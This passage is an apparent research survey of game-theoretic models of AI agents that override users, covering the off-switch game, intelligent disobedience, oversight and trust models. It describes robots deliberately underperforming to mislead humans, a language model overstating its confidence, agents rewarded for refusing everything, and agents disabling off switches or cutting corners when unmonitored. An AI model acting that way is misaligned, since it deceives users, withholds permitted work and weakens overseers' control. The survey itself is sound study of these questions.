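# Repeated interaction in models of AI agents that override their users: trust, retries and switching

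## One-shot models of an agent that overrides its user

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing files, sending messages, making purchases and running other programs. It usually follows its user's instructions, but sometimes it disobeys one because following it looks likely to cause harm. Researchers study this behaviour under several names, including command rejection, intelligent disobedience and AI rebellion, and some have built mathematical models of when an agent serves its user better by disobeying. Most of these models are one-shot, meaning that the user makes one request, the agent complies or does not, each side receives a payoff, and the interaction ends.

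One-shot models leave out what users do when they return after an override. Users may trust the agent less, or more. They may rephrase the request, watch the agent more closely, or take the job to another model, and each of these reactions changes the value of the agent's decision. One-shot models are still the place to start, because they supply the terms and calculations that any longer model has to extend.

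### Overrides, justified and mistaken

Guide dogs are the standard example of useful disobedience. A trained dog stands still if told to walk forward while a car is approaching. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that software agents and robots need the same capacity, and describes five steps that lead up to it. The agent holds standing goals, such as keeping its user safe. It works out what the user currently wants, and then how the user plans to achieve it. It checks whether that plan conflicts with its standing goals. If it does, the agent tries to resolve the conflict, and may propose another plan, ask what the user meant or, if necessary, override the command to prevent harm. The conflict can arise later in the plan than the current command. In one of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its user asks for, but recognises that the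 route ends at a crossing the user cannot safely manage.

An override is an agent's decision not to do what its user told it to do. Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to delete a folder of old invoices. The agent looks through the folder first and finds some invoices that seem recent enough that the tax office might still ask for them. It estimates a 20% chance that deleting the folder would do serious harm. It can override the bookkeeper in several ways. It can openly decline to delete the folder, which is a refusal. It can start deleting and stop midway if it finds a file that changes its estimate. Or it can do something else, such as moving the folder to a backup drive, where the invoices are out of the bookkeeper's way but still exist.

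Working software shows the same variety. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built planning agents for simulated drones that must stay out of hazardous "red zones", even if the user's orders imply a route through them. When one type of agent finds itself violating a rule, it stops and waits for a new command. The other type repairs its plan and still tries to complete the user's task, though not necessarily in the way the user expected. If its next move would enter a red zone, it picks the move that ends closest to the destination while staying outside, and continues from there. Neither type broke a rule in the tests.

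It also matters how openly an agent overrides its user. In its published statement of how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines all or part of a task. Claude should make clear that it is not helping, though it need not give its reasons, and it should not quietly deliver a watered-down version of the task. Anthropic also prefers an early refusal to a late one, just as a surgeon should decline an operation beforehand rather than walk out partway through. If an agent stops halfway through deleting a folder of invoices, the result may be worse than either keeping the whole folder or deleting it all, because nobody can tell what it used to contain.

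Some failures to follow instructions only look like overrides. Mirsky points out that a machine with no autonomy cannot disobey, but may seem rebellious when it misreads an instruction. OpenAI (2025), in its published rules for its own models, likewise treats misread instructions and errors of execution as separate problems from harmful instructions. A bookkeeper's agent that deletes the wrong folder because two folders have similar names has made a mistake, not overridden the bookkeeper. An instruction violation is a breach of an explicit instruction with no protective purpose, such as when the agent tidies the payroll files out of habit after the bookkeeper has told it to leave them alone.

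An override is justified if the request would have done harm, and mistaken otherwise. Which it is depends on facts about the folder that the agent does not have when it decides. Suppose the agent receives a hundred requests like the bookkeeper's and estimates a 20% chance of harm for each. If it is well calibrated, about twenty of the requests would do harm. If it overrides all hundred, about eighty of the overrides are mistaken, even if it judged every request carefully. A bookkeeper affected by one of those mistakes sees only that the agent would not delete some useless files.

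### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known one-shot model, examines what would give an agent a reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is positive if the action helps the human and negative if it hurts. The robot's only aim is to do well by the human, but it does not know U. The human knows U, or can at least tell whether it is positive.

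The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once without asking the human, who then gets U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The bookkeeper's agent has the same choices. It can delete the folder, refuse, or hold the deletion and ask whether the tax office might want the invoices. Asking is not yet an override, because the agent will still follow the bookkeeper's answer.

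Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a human who knows U allows the action when U is +10 and stops it when U is −20, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Deferring is therefore the best option, even though the robot expects the action to do more harm than good.

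If the human always chooses rightly, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is worth at least as much as acting, which is worth E[U], and switching off, which is worth 0. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value to someone who can use it well.

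The robot gains less from deferring as it becomes more confident that its action is good, but if the human never errs, it loses nothing by leaving the switch in place. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average and deferring is worth 9, so the human's veto adds only 2. When the robot is certain that the action is good, the veto adds nothing.

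These results depend on the human's decision following U. If the switch let the action through at random half the time, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. The human's veto is useful to the robot because it provides evidence about U.

### When the human makes mistakes

People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Putting an off switch in front of the toddler would be irresponsible because, unlike the car, the toddler has almost no idea what the car should do.

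Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, made the effect of error easy to compute for any belief the robot might hold. All that matters is how likely U is to be positive, how large it is on average when positive and when negative, and how often the human chooses wrongly in each case. Let the human err with probability e either way. With the first set of numbers, the robot that defers collects the +10 only when the human rightly lets it through, and suffers the −20 when the human wrongly does:

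0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

If the human errs 10% of the time, the value of deferring falls from 6 to 4.6. It reaches 0 at an error rate of about 43%, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off. For the more confident robot, which gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, deferring is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the human's error rate, and acting at once is worth 7. This robot therefore bypasses the human once the error rate exceeds about 18%.

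The two kinds of error need not be equally common. Someone who has just asked to delete a folder will probably say yes to "are you sure?" without opening it. Asking for confirmation does not protect against the agent's uncertainty if the user approves by reflex. When the human approves everything, good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 8 = −2, the same as acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves used a gentler picture of human error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. The chance that the human lets the action through is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the +10 action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action less than 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.1, where a flat 12% error rate would have left 4.3. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with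 mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because those reversals depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty about U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the reversals were random. When the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero, so any error by the human makes deferring a loss.

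An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person it serves. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the robot needs calibrated uncertainty about its objective and must treat the human's interventions as reasonably rational signals of that objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if the robot can learn about U in some other way, it may prefer to disable the off switch, learn, and decide afterwards. *The Veto Variable* also cites work by Carey showing that a robot that starts with a wrong picture of human values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent that.

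### Hidden information and messages

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows and more. But an agent that has just read a folder knows things about it that its owner has forgotten. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, which is close to the bookkeeper's, a person wants some files deleted. The person knows which of two operating system versions is running, and the assistant knows which version its deletion code fits. Code that fits has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the modern one. Modern code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails gracefully on the modern system, for a payoff of −1. If the assistant always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, they average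 1.75. So the assistant sometimes does best by not asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its aims. Garber and colleagues also construct a case in which giving the human more information leads the assistant to defer less often.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which the human sends the robot examples of what they prefer, and the robot uses these to estimate their tastes before it chooses. The original conclusions still hold. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot whose estimate included no measure of uncertainty never deferred. The paper also adds a penalty for messages, such as the effort of a busy person who has to answer questions. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because the exchange takes effort and gives it no new information. The bookkeeper's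 agent is uncertain, so with this penalty it should defer only when the answer is worth more than the interruption.

### A game in which the agent has the last word

A robot that defers in the off-switch game leaves the final decision to the human. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), the agent makes the final decision within a single round. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The human first proposes an action. The agent then either obeys, and the action happens, or disobeys, and nothing changes.

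Each action open to the human reaches the human's goal, harms the human, or does neither. The human can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but cannot tell a harmful action from a harmless one that doesn't reach the goal. The agent can tell all three apart. For example, a blind person with a guide dog knows that going through her own front door gets her home. On the pavement, she cannot tell whether her next step will land on clear ground or in traffic, but the dog can.

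The payoffs for one round are as follows, with the human's first and the agent's second. The agent's penalty for obeying a harmful order comes from the version of the game that Hornig and Mirsky wrote to train software agents.

| Proposed action | Agent obeys | Agent disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Harms the human | −1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

The game can be solved by working backwards from the agent's reply. The agent gains by disobeying a harmful proposal and loses by disobeying either of the other two kinds, so it disobeys only harmful proposals. Hornig and Mirsky write in one sentence that the agent also disobeys harmless actions that miss the goal, but their formula and the payoffs both imply that it obeys them. The human can predict the agent's replies, so if an action that reaches the goal is available, the human proposes it and the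 agent obeys, with payoffs of 1 for the human and 0 for the agent. If none is available, the human gets 0 whatever they propose, because the agent blocks harmful actions and the others don't reach the goal. These pairs of strategies are equilibria, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

In Hornig and Mirsky's model, the agent receives no reward when the human reaches the goal, but the human reaches it anyway. They conclude that a designer could reward an agent for safety alone and leave the choice of goal to the person. They also work out a version with many steps, in which the same rewards can keep the human safe but stuck short of the goal.

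The agent in this game never makes a mistaken override because it always knows which actions are harmful, which the bookkeeper's agent does not. Suppose an agent with the payoffs in the table knew only that a proposal which does not reach the goal is harmful with probability p. Disobeying would bring it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and obeying would bring −p, so it should disobey when p is above one third. At 20%, it should obey and delete the folder. The one-third threshold follows from setting every reward and penalty to 1, and was not chosen with invoices in mind.

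### A simple threshold for overriding

It is better to state the stakes openly. The following rule is this reference's own simplification, pared down so that later complications have something to attach to. Let p be the agent's probability that the request is harmful, B the benefit of fulfilling a harmless request, and H the harm done by fulfilling a harmful one, with B and H in the same units. If the agent obeys, the user gains B with probability 1 − p and loses H with probability p, which averages (1 − p)B − pH. If the agent overrides, nothing happens, and the value is 0. Overriding is better when

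pH > (1 − p)B, that is, when p > B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the override threshold, the probability of harm above which overriding has the higher expected value. It depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the two are equal, the agent should override when harm is more likely than not. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10.

Suppose deleting the folder is worth B = 1 to the bookkeeper in tidiness and disk space, and losing invoices that the tax office wants does harm H = 9. The agent's 20% probability of harm is twice the threshold, so it overrides. Obeying would have had an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Over a hundred such requests, overriding prevents 180 units of harm and forgoes 80 units of benefit, a net gain of 100, even though about eighty of the overrides are mistaken. Users who judge the agent by how often it was wrong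 will therefore reach the opposite opinion from users who judge it by the total value of its decisions.

The gain also depends on the agent's 20% estimate being accurate. Suppose only 5% of the requests it rates at 20% would really do harm. Obeying would then be worth an average of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 per request, which the agent forgoes by overriding. The agent couldn't detect this error from a single decision. It would need to find out afterwards what happened with the requests it blocked.

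The same arithmetic applies to asking first, the middle option of the off-switch game. If the bookkeeper knows for certain whether the tax office needs the invoices, asking is worth 0.8, compared with 0 for refusing and −1 for deleting. If the bookkeeper errs with probability e in either direction, asking is worth 0.8 − 2.6e, which beats refusing as long as e is below about 31%. So even past the threshold where refusing beats deleting, refusing without asking is the right choice only when the user is a poor judge of the question or an answer is too hard to get.

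Developers reason in similar terms without writing down the formula. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the probability and severity of harm, and to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, so that its reply works as a policy for all of them. Anthropic considers some tasks so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to hurt others. Under the rule above, a threshold of one in a thousand means that the harm is 999 times the benefit. Anthropic considers other tasks fine even if most senders intend harm, because they can do little harm or because the benefit to the other senders is large. This corresponds to a threshold above one half, which occurs when H is smaller than B. Anthropic also warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, which in the rule means that B is not zero.

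### What a single round leaves out

All of these calculations end as soon as the agent has decided and the payoffs have arrived, so they rely on four implicit assumptions.

The user in a one-shot model does not learn from the agent's overrides. In the threshold rule, the bookkeeper loses only B, the value of one tidy folder, from a mistaken override. The bookkeeper does not conclude that the agent is fussy or hesitate to give it the next job. A justified override does not increase the bookkeeper's trust in the agent either.

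One-shot models leave out any second request, but most people do not accept a refusal as final. The bookkeeper can type the instruction again, or explain that the accountant already has copies. That explanation may be true, in which case the agent's 20% estimate was too high, or the bookkeeper may be giving it only because it is the quickest way to get the job done.

In these games, only the agent can do the work. In practice, the bookkeeper could switch to another company's model or delete the folder by hand. Economists call such an alternative an outside option, and leaving it out makes the agent look more powerful than it is.

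Last, these models assume that the override works. In the Intelligent Disobedience Game, disobeying leaves the world exactly as it was, and the threshold rule scores an override at 0 for the same reason. But if the bookkeeper deletes the folder by hand a minute later, the invoices are lost anyway and the override has only caused annoyance.

Researchers who built these models acknowledge that a single round is a restriction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their game a one-shot decision problem and leave the sequential case to future work. Garber and colleagues list the single round among the assumptions they would like to relax, along with free feedback, shared payoffs and a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a repeated signalling game may better describe the exchange between person and machine. *The Oversight Game* (2025) already contains the off-switch game as a special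 case of a model with many states.

In a repeated game, the same players play over many rounds and can base their choices on what happened in earlier ones. This allows behaviour that would make no sense in a single round. A user can stop delegating to an agent that has let them down, and an agent can accept a small loss now to keep a user's trust. Anthropic applies the idea to honesty, arguing that because Claude talks with so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

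To add up payoffs that arrive at different times, game theorists discount the later ones. They multiply the next round's payoff by a number δ between 0 and 1, the following round's by δ², and so on. The discount factor δ can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, adds up to 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 100 when δ is 0.99. Suppose the agent is worth 0.1 to the bookkeeper on each ordinary request, and δ is 0.95. Future requests are then worth 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9 in total, nearly twice what the agent saved by not deleting the invoices.

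## Models with several rounds and what they leave out

Several models of people and agents already run for more than one step. From one decision to the next, they carry over the request that the agent just blocked, what the person has learned about the agent, or whether the person still uses it, depending on the model. Only one of them has an agent that blocks its user's orders for the user's own safety, and in that model the user never changes their opinion of the agent or stops using it.

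### Asking again after a refusal

Hornig and Mirsky extend their Intelligent Disobedience Game from one round to n. The payoffs in each round stay the same, later payoffs count as much as earlier ones, and the game ends when the human reaches the goal or comes to harm. A blocked proposal still changes nothing, so the human can repeat it or try another.

A safety trap is a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. For example, a blind person on a traffic island with no safe crossing is in a safety trap. She can walk around the island, but every step off it leads into traffic and her guide dog blocks each one, so she never gets home. The agent earns a point for every harmful step it blocks, so it can collect points in a trap forever and prefers the trap to the goal.

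Hornig and Mirsky solve the game by backward induction, which means solving the last round first and using the answer to solve the round before it. Suppose an available action reaches the goal, and the human proposes it every time. If the agent obeys, the game ends and the agent gets 0. If it disobeys, it loses a point and gets the same proposal again. An agent that kept refusing would lose points without limit, so it obeys at once. They conclude that if the goal can be reached from the starting point, best play by both sides reaches it in a finite number of steps. If it can't, the game begins in a safety trap and never ends.

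Persistence works here because the agent knows that the proposal is harmless. Repeating a harmful proposal only earns the agent more points. The bookkeeper's agent does not know which kind of request it has received, and that changes the effect of persistence. Say it gives the deletion a probability p of being harmful, and the bookkeeper will repeat the request until the agent obeys. With the game's payoffs and a discount factor δ, refusing forever is worth (2p − 1)/(1 − δ) to the agent and obeying now is worth −p. Refusing is better when

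p > 1/(3 − δ).

With a single round, δ is 0 and the threshold is one third, as in the one-step game. With δ at 0.95, the threshold rises to about 49%. An agent that thought the deletion had a 40% chance of doing harm would therefore refuse a bookkeeper who asked once but obey one who would never stop asking, even though it learns nothing new about the invoices from the repetition.

Another problem is that the reward for blocking harmful actions can favor an agent that refuses everything. Suppose the bookkeeper must delete one of three folders to make room for a software update. Two hold records that the business still needs, and one holds duplicates. The bookkeeper cannot tell them apart and picks one at random each time. An agent that blocks only the harmful deletions will block two on average before the bookkeeper picks the duplicates, so it earns an average of 2 points. An agent that refuses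 everything gains a point two thirds of the time and loses one a third of the time, which averages a third of a point per round. Because the rounds never end, its average total keeps growing and passes 2 in the seventh round. With discounting, refusing everything still earns more whenever δ is above 0.75.

Hornig and Mirsky's proof avoids this case by having the human propose only actions that lead towards the goal. A human who cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones may not be able to do that. A designer could instead drop the reward for blocking and keep the penalty for obeying a harmful order. Blocking a harmful proposal would then be worth 0 and obeying it −1, so the agent would still block it but would gain nothing from receiving another harmful proposal.

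The human in this game also learns nothing from a refusal. If the agent blocks only harmful deletions, the bookkeeper could infer from one refusal that the folder should be left alone. A bookkeeper who ruled out each refused folder would find the duplicates after an average of one refusal instead of two.

Hornig and Mirsky name two further limits. Their environment never changes, though a dangerous road may be clear a minute later, and their agent never makes mistakes. They warn that a faulty agent makes safety traps especially dangerous, because it may eventually obey a harmful order. If an agent misses one harmful proposal in a hundred, a person who makes a hundred such proposals has a 63% chance of coming to harm.

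### Choosing when to ask and when to check

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati study supervision instead of refusal. They start with an agent whose behaviour is already fixed and add a layer of choice around it. At each step the agent has an action ready and chooses to "play", which means carrying it out, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees in the same step. Otherwise the action goes ahead. They give the human no way to stop an agent that does not ask, because they want to know what would lead an agent to ask of its own accord.

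Their main guarantee applies to Markov potential games. In a Markov game, what happens next depends only on the current state and the players' current choices. In a potential game, a single function, Φ, works for every player: whenever one player changes strategy and the others do not, that player's total payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's total payoff is therefore Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other players' strategies.

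Suppose the agent stops asking in one state and its own payoff rises. Its remainder depends only on the human's behavior, which has not changed, so Φ must have risen. The human's payoff changes by the rise in Φ plus any change in the human's remainder. If that remainder does not fall when the agent stops asking, the human cannot be worse off. Overman and Bayati call this condition the ask-burden assumption. It can fail if people benefit from being asked. For example, a bookkeeper who learns what is in the folders by answering questions about them may lose that knowledge when the questions stop.

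The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The guarantee then holds by definition, since anything that raises one payoff raises the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. Someone has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe, which is difficult when that depends on something nobody knows yet, such as whether the tax office will want the invoices.

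They also prove that, among all the ways of playing that never lead to an unsafe action, the one with the least asking and overseeing is stable, in that neither side can do better by a change that keeps things safe. It need not be the only stable outcome. Take the deletion with its 20% chance of doing 9 units of harm, an expected loss of 1.8. Let asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each, and let a proper check always prevent the harm. The shared payoffs are then:

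| | Bookkeeper trusts | Bookkeeper oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| Agent asks | −1.9 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the bookkeeper to oversee. But if the bookkeeper approves everything without looking, asking only wastes effort, so the agent should stop. If the agent never asks, the bookkeeper gains nothing by being ready to oversee. The outcome where the agent plays and the bookkeeper trusts is therefore stable too, and the pair can leave it only if both change at once. Learning has been proved to lead to a stable outcome in these games, but the proof doesn't establish which one.

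The guarantee weakens when the human and the agent want slightly different things. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by up to κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can lower the human's total reward by as much as 4κ/(1 − δ). With κ at 0.1, that is 4 units when δ is 0.9 and 40 when δ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weakest in long relationships. It also assumes the human's strategy stays the same as the agent becomes more independent, so it doesn't cover a bookkeeper who starts answering the agent's questions less carefully when there are fewer of them.

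Overman and Bayati tested the idea in two settings. In the first, an agent learned to cross a grid, and the researchers then put lava in three places along its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but could not find the way, so it corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Over training, the share of runs with a violation fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps in which both players intervened fell from about half to about 28%.

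The second setting used 144 scenarios of office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions do not make clear who the guests are. Language models played both the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, while the simulated human oversaw at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. The chance of failure at a risky point was also set high, between 50% and 95%. The bookkeeper's 20% is a harder case, because a person who finds nothing wrong four times out of five has more reason to stop looking.

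*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) models a robot that can choose a plan every supervisor would accept or an easier one that some would reject. The supervisor can inspect the plan, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. Often no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the supervisor always checks, the robot chooses the acceptable plan and checking becomes unnecessary, but if the supervisor never checks, the robot takes the easier plan. The supervisor does better to check at random, often enough that the robot gains nothing by cutting corners. If the robot gains 1 from the easier plan and loses 5 when it is stopped, checking slightly more than one job in five is enough. Sengupta and colleagues analyse a single round, which they call a first step towards a repeated game in which trust could develop.

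### A user who learns about the robot

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, built a model in which the human does learn. A human and a robot act at the same time over several steps, each with its own reward. The robot knows both rewards, but the human has to infer the robot's reward from its actions.

In one example, a person asks a robot to fetch two plates and it returns with one. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches the rest. In fact, the robot could have carried both. It brought one to make the task look hard, so it overrode the request without protecting anyone.

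In Losey and Sadigh's numerical version of the example, either the robot or the human can bring up to two plates in each of two rounds. Every plate on the table at the end is worth 1 to each of them. Bringing u plates in a round costs the robot 0.2 × u² and the human 0.25 × u². If the human knows the robot's costs, the robot brings two plates in each round and gets 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, while the human gets 4 for doing nothing. If the human is still learning those costs and takes the robot's behaviour at face value, the robot brings one plate and then stops. The human overestimates the robot's costs and brings two plates. With three plates on the table, the robot gets 2.8 and the human gets 2.

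Losey and Sadigh call this human "trusting" because the human learns from the robot's actions without suspecting that the robot chose them to influence the human. They compare this with a fully rational human, who knows that the robot may be trying to mislead. Suspicion helps only when the human already has a good idea of how hard carrying is for the robot. A rational human who starts out fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot is not misled, and the robot brings all four plates. A rational human who starts out with no idea gets two plates, the same as the trusting human.

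Influence of this kind can also help the person. In a simulation where a human and a robot push a table together, the robot that planned around the human's learning began by pulling the table the wrong way. The simulated human concluded that the robot did not care much about the goal, so the human took over. Both did better than when the robot ignored the human's learning. When the simulated human did not learn as the robot expected, the early pull could waste effort, and the robot sometimes did worse than one that simply helped.

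Losey and Sadigh then tried the idea on ten volunteers aged 18 to 29, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. Each person did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. People did more of the work with the disruptive robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, although that was the goal of both robots. Participants still rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.45 and 5.05, a difference that could be due to chance.

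The study was small, and the disruptive robot followed a simple rule inspired by the model, not the strategy the model would compute. Still, the study shows that people can confidently draw a wrong conclusion about a machine's aims within a few trials. Users will interpret overrides in the same way. If an agent refuses to delete a folder, the bookkeeper may conclude that it is careful, that it is incompetent, or that sorting old files is now the bookkeeper's job. An agent that plans around those conclusions could refuse in order to influence what the bookkeeper thinks of it. Losey and Sadigh did not ask whether people would use either robot again, and participants could not switch to a different one.

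### Corrigibility over many rounds

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge of it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds. The agent has five aims, in strict order of priority: to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and be useful. Nayebi also adds a measure of the gradual loss of human control and lets the agent create copies of itself, which must inherit the same aims.

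The main multi-round theorem limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned its aims imperfectly. For the theorem to apply, the safety aims must outweigh competing aims by a margin of more than 2δ/(1 − δ) times the largest payoff possible in one round. This condition is demanding because the margin for avoiding irreversible effects can never exceed the weight on that aim. The largest payoff is more than four times that weight, since the three aims above it all weigh more. So δ/(1 − δ) must be below 1/8, which means δ must be below 1/9. Raising the weights does not help, because the margin and the largest payoff grow together.

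The guarantee therefore covers only agents that give the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the current one. Even then, the upper bound on the chance of failure rises quickly with the number of rounds. When δ is 0.1, one of the factors that multiply the agent's errors is about 11,000 after five rounds.

In this model the agent is supposed to wait for approval every time, so it never refuses an order for the user's own good. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant and switches the agent off whenever letting it continue looks worse than stopping it. A bookkeeper reviewing the fortieth request of the day may not be that vigilant.

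### Users who can leave

In three models from 2025 and 2026, the user has an alternative to the agent. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user faces a series of tasks and can either pay an agent a fee to do each one or do it herself with more effort. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It may be honest or strategic, and more or less able, and the user learns about its honesty and ability over time. She sees the agent succeed or fail only on tasks she delegates.

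Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to a user, doing it herself costs her 4, and the agent's fee is 1. She gets 6 if she does the task herself. If she delegates, she gets on average 10 times the agent's chance of success, minus 1, so she should delegate only if that chance is above 70%. The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, so it benefits from her delegating every time, as long as failures don't ruin its reputation.

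Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two periods and find that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. Sometimes the agent gains by understating its confidence. If it expects to fail, a low report leads the user to do the task herself, so she never sees the agent fail.

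They also put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting eliminates 68% of what the user and agent could have gained from delegation.

The agent in this game never disobeys, and the uncertainty is about whether it will succeed, not whether the task is harmful. But the same incentive applies to an agent that can refuse harmful tasks. If it earns a fee for every job it completes and may lose the bookkeeper by refusing, it has a reason to report a 20% risk as 5%.

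Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, let users change how closely they check a product or stop using it altogether. They define trust as checking less often. The other player is the developer, which sells either a safe product or an unsafe one that is cheaper to make. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and others check every round and stop using it after a bad result. Two more types start by doing the same, but one comes to trust the product after a run of good rounds and the other comes to distrust it after a run of bad ones. Both then check only occasionally.

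When the product is safe, checking less often avoids much of the loss from checking. Suppose each safe round is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.1. Over 100 rounds, a user who always checks loses 0.1 per round to checking, while one who checks the first five rounds and then one round in ten loses about 0.015. If the product is unsafe and each use does 1 unit of harm, a user who always adopts it loses 1 per round. A user who stops using it after the first round but keeps checking every round loses about 0.11 per round, nearly all of it from checking.

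Over time, users and developers copy whatever has worked best for others like them. Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that many people use, and safe products that many people use. The third requires penalties for unsafe products that exceed the extra cost of safety, and checks easy enough that users keep making them occasionally. Users' caution is not enough by itself because it fades once nearly every product is safe. People who never check then do best and others copy them, so a developer can release an unsafe product without losing customers.

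*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who deals with several AI agents, each with goals that differ somewhat from hers. Competition among them can serve her nearly as well as a perfectly aligned agent if some weighted mix of their goals comes close to her own. The result also holds in a version where she tries all the agents for a while and then picks the best. A bookkeeper with one agent that is too reluctant to delete files and another that is too eager might meet the condition. If every agent on the market is too reluctant, no mix of their goals comes close to what the bookkeeper wants. The model doesn't cover users who leave an agent because of a particular refusal.

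### What each model includes

The table leaves out the monitoring game of Sengupta and colleagues because it has only one round. No model in the table combines an agent that overrides its user to protect them with a user who can learn from the override, ask again, check more closely or leave. The Intelligent Disobedience Game comes closest to modeling such an agent, and *Trust or Check?* comes closest to modeling such a user.

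| Model | Agent overrides to protect the user | User learns about the agent | Second request after an override | Level of supervision changes | User can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-step Intelligent Disobedience Game (Hornig and Mirsky) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| *The Oversight Game* | No | Only by adapting during training | No | Yes | Can only shut the agent down |
| Trusting-human model (Losey and Sadigh) | No | Yes | No | No, but the human may take over the work | No |
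| Multi-round off-switch game (Nayebi) | No | No | No | No | Can only shut the agent down |
| *The Confidence Game* (Arghal and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, one task at a time |
| *Trust or Check?* (Bashir and colleagues) | No | Yes, about the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Emergent Alignment via Competition* | No | Yes, during a trial period | No | No | Chooses among agents once |

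## How refusals change users' trust

A returning user already has an opinion of the agent. Psychologists who study trust in machines usually define it as the expectation that the machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. In Losey and Sadigh's model, a person tries to work out a robot's objective, but most models of trust deal with the simpler question of how often the machine does its job well. A refusal can change the user's answer even if the refusal was right.

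### Trust as a running tally

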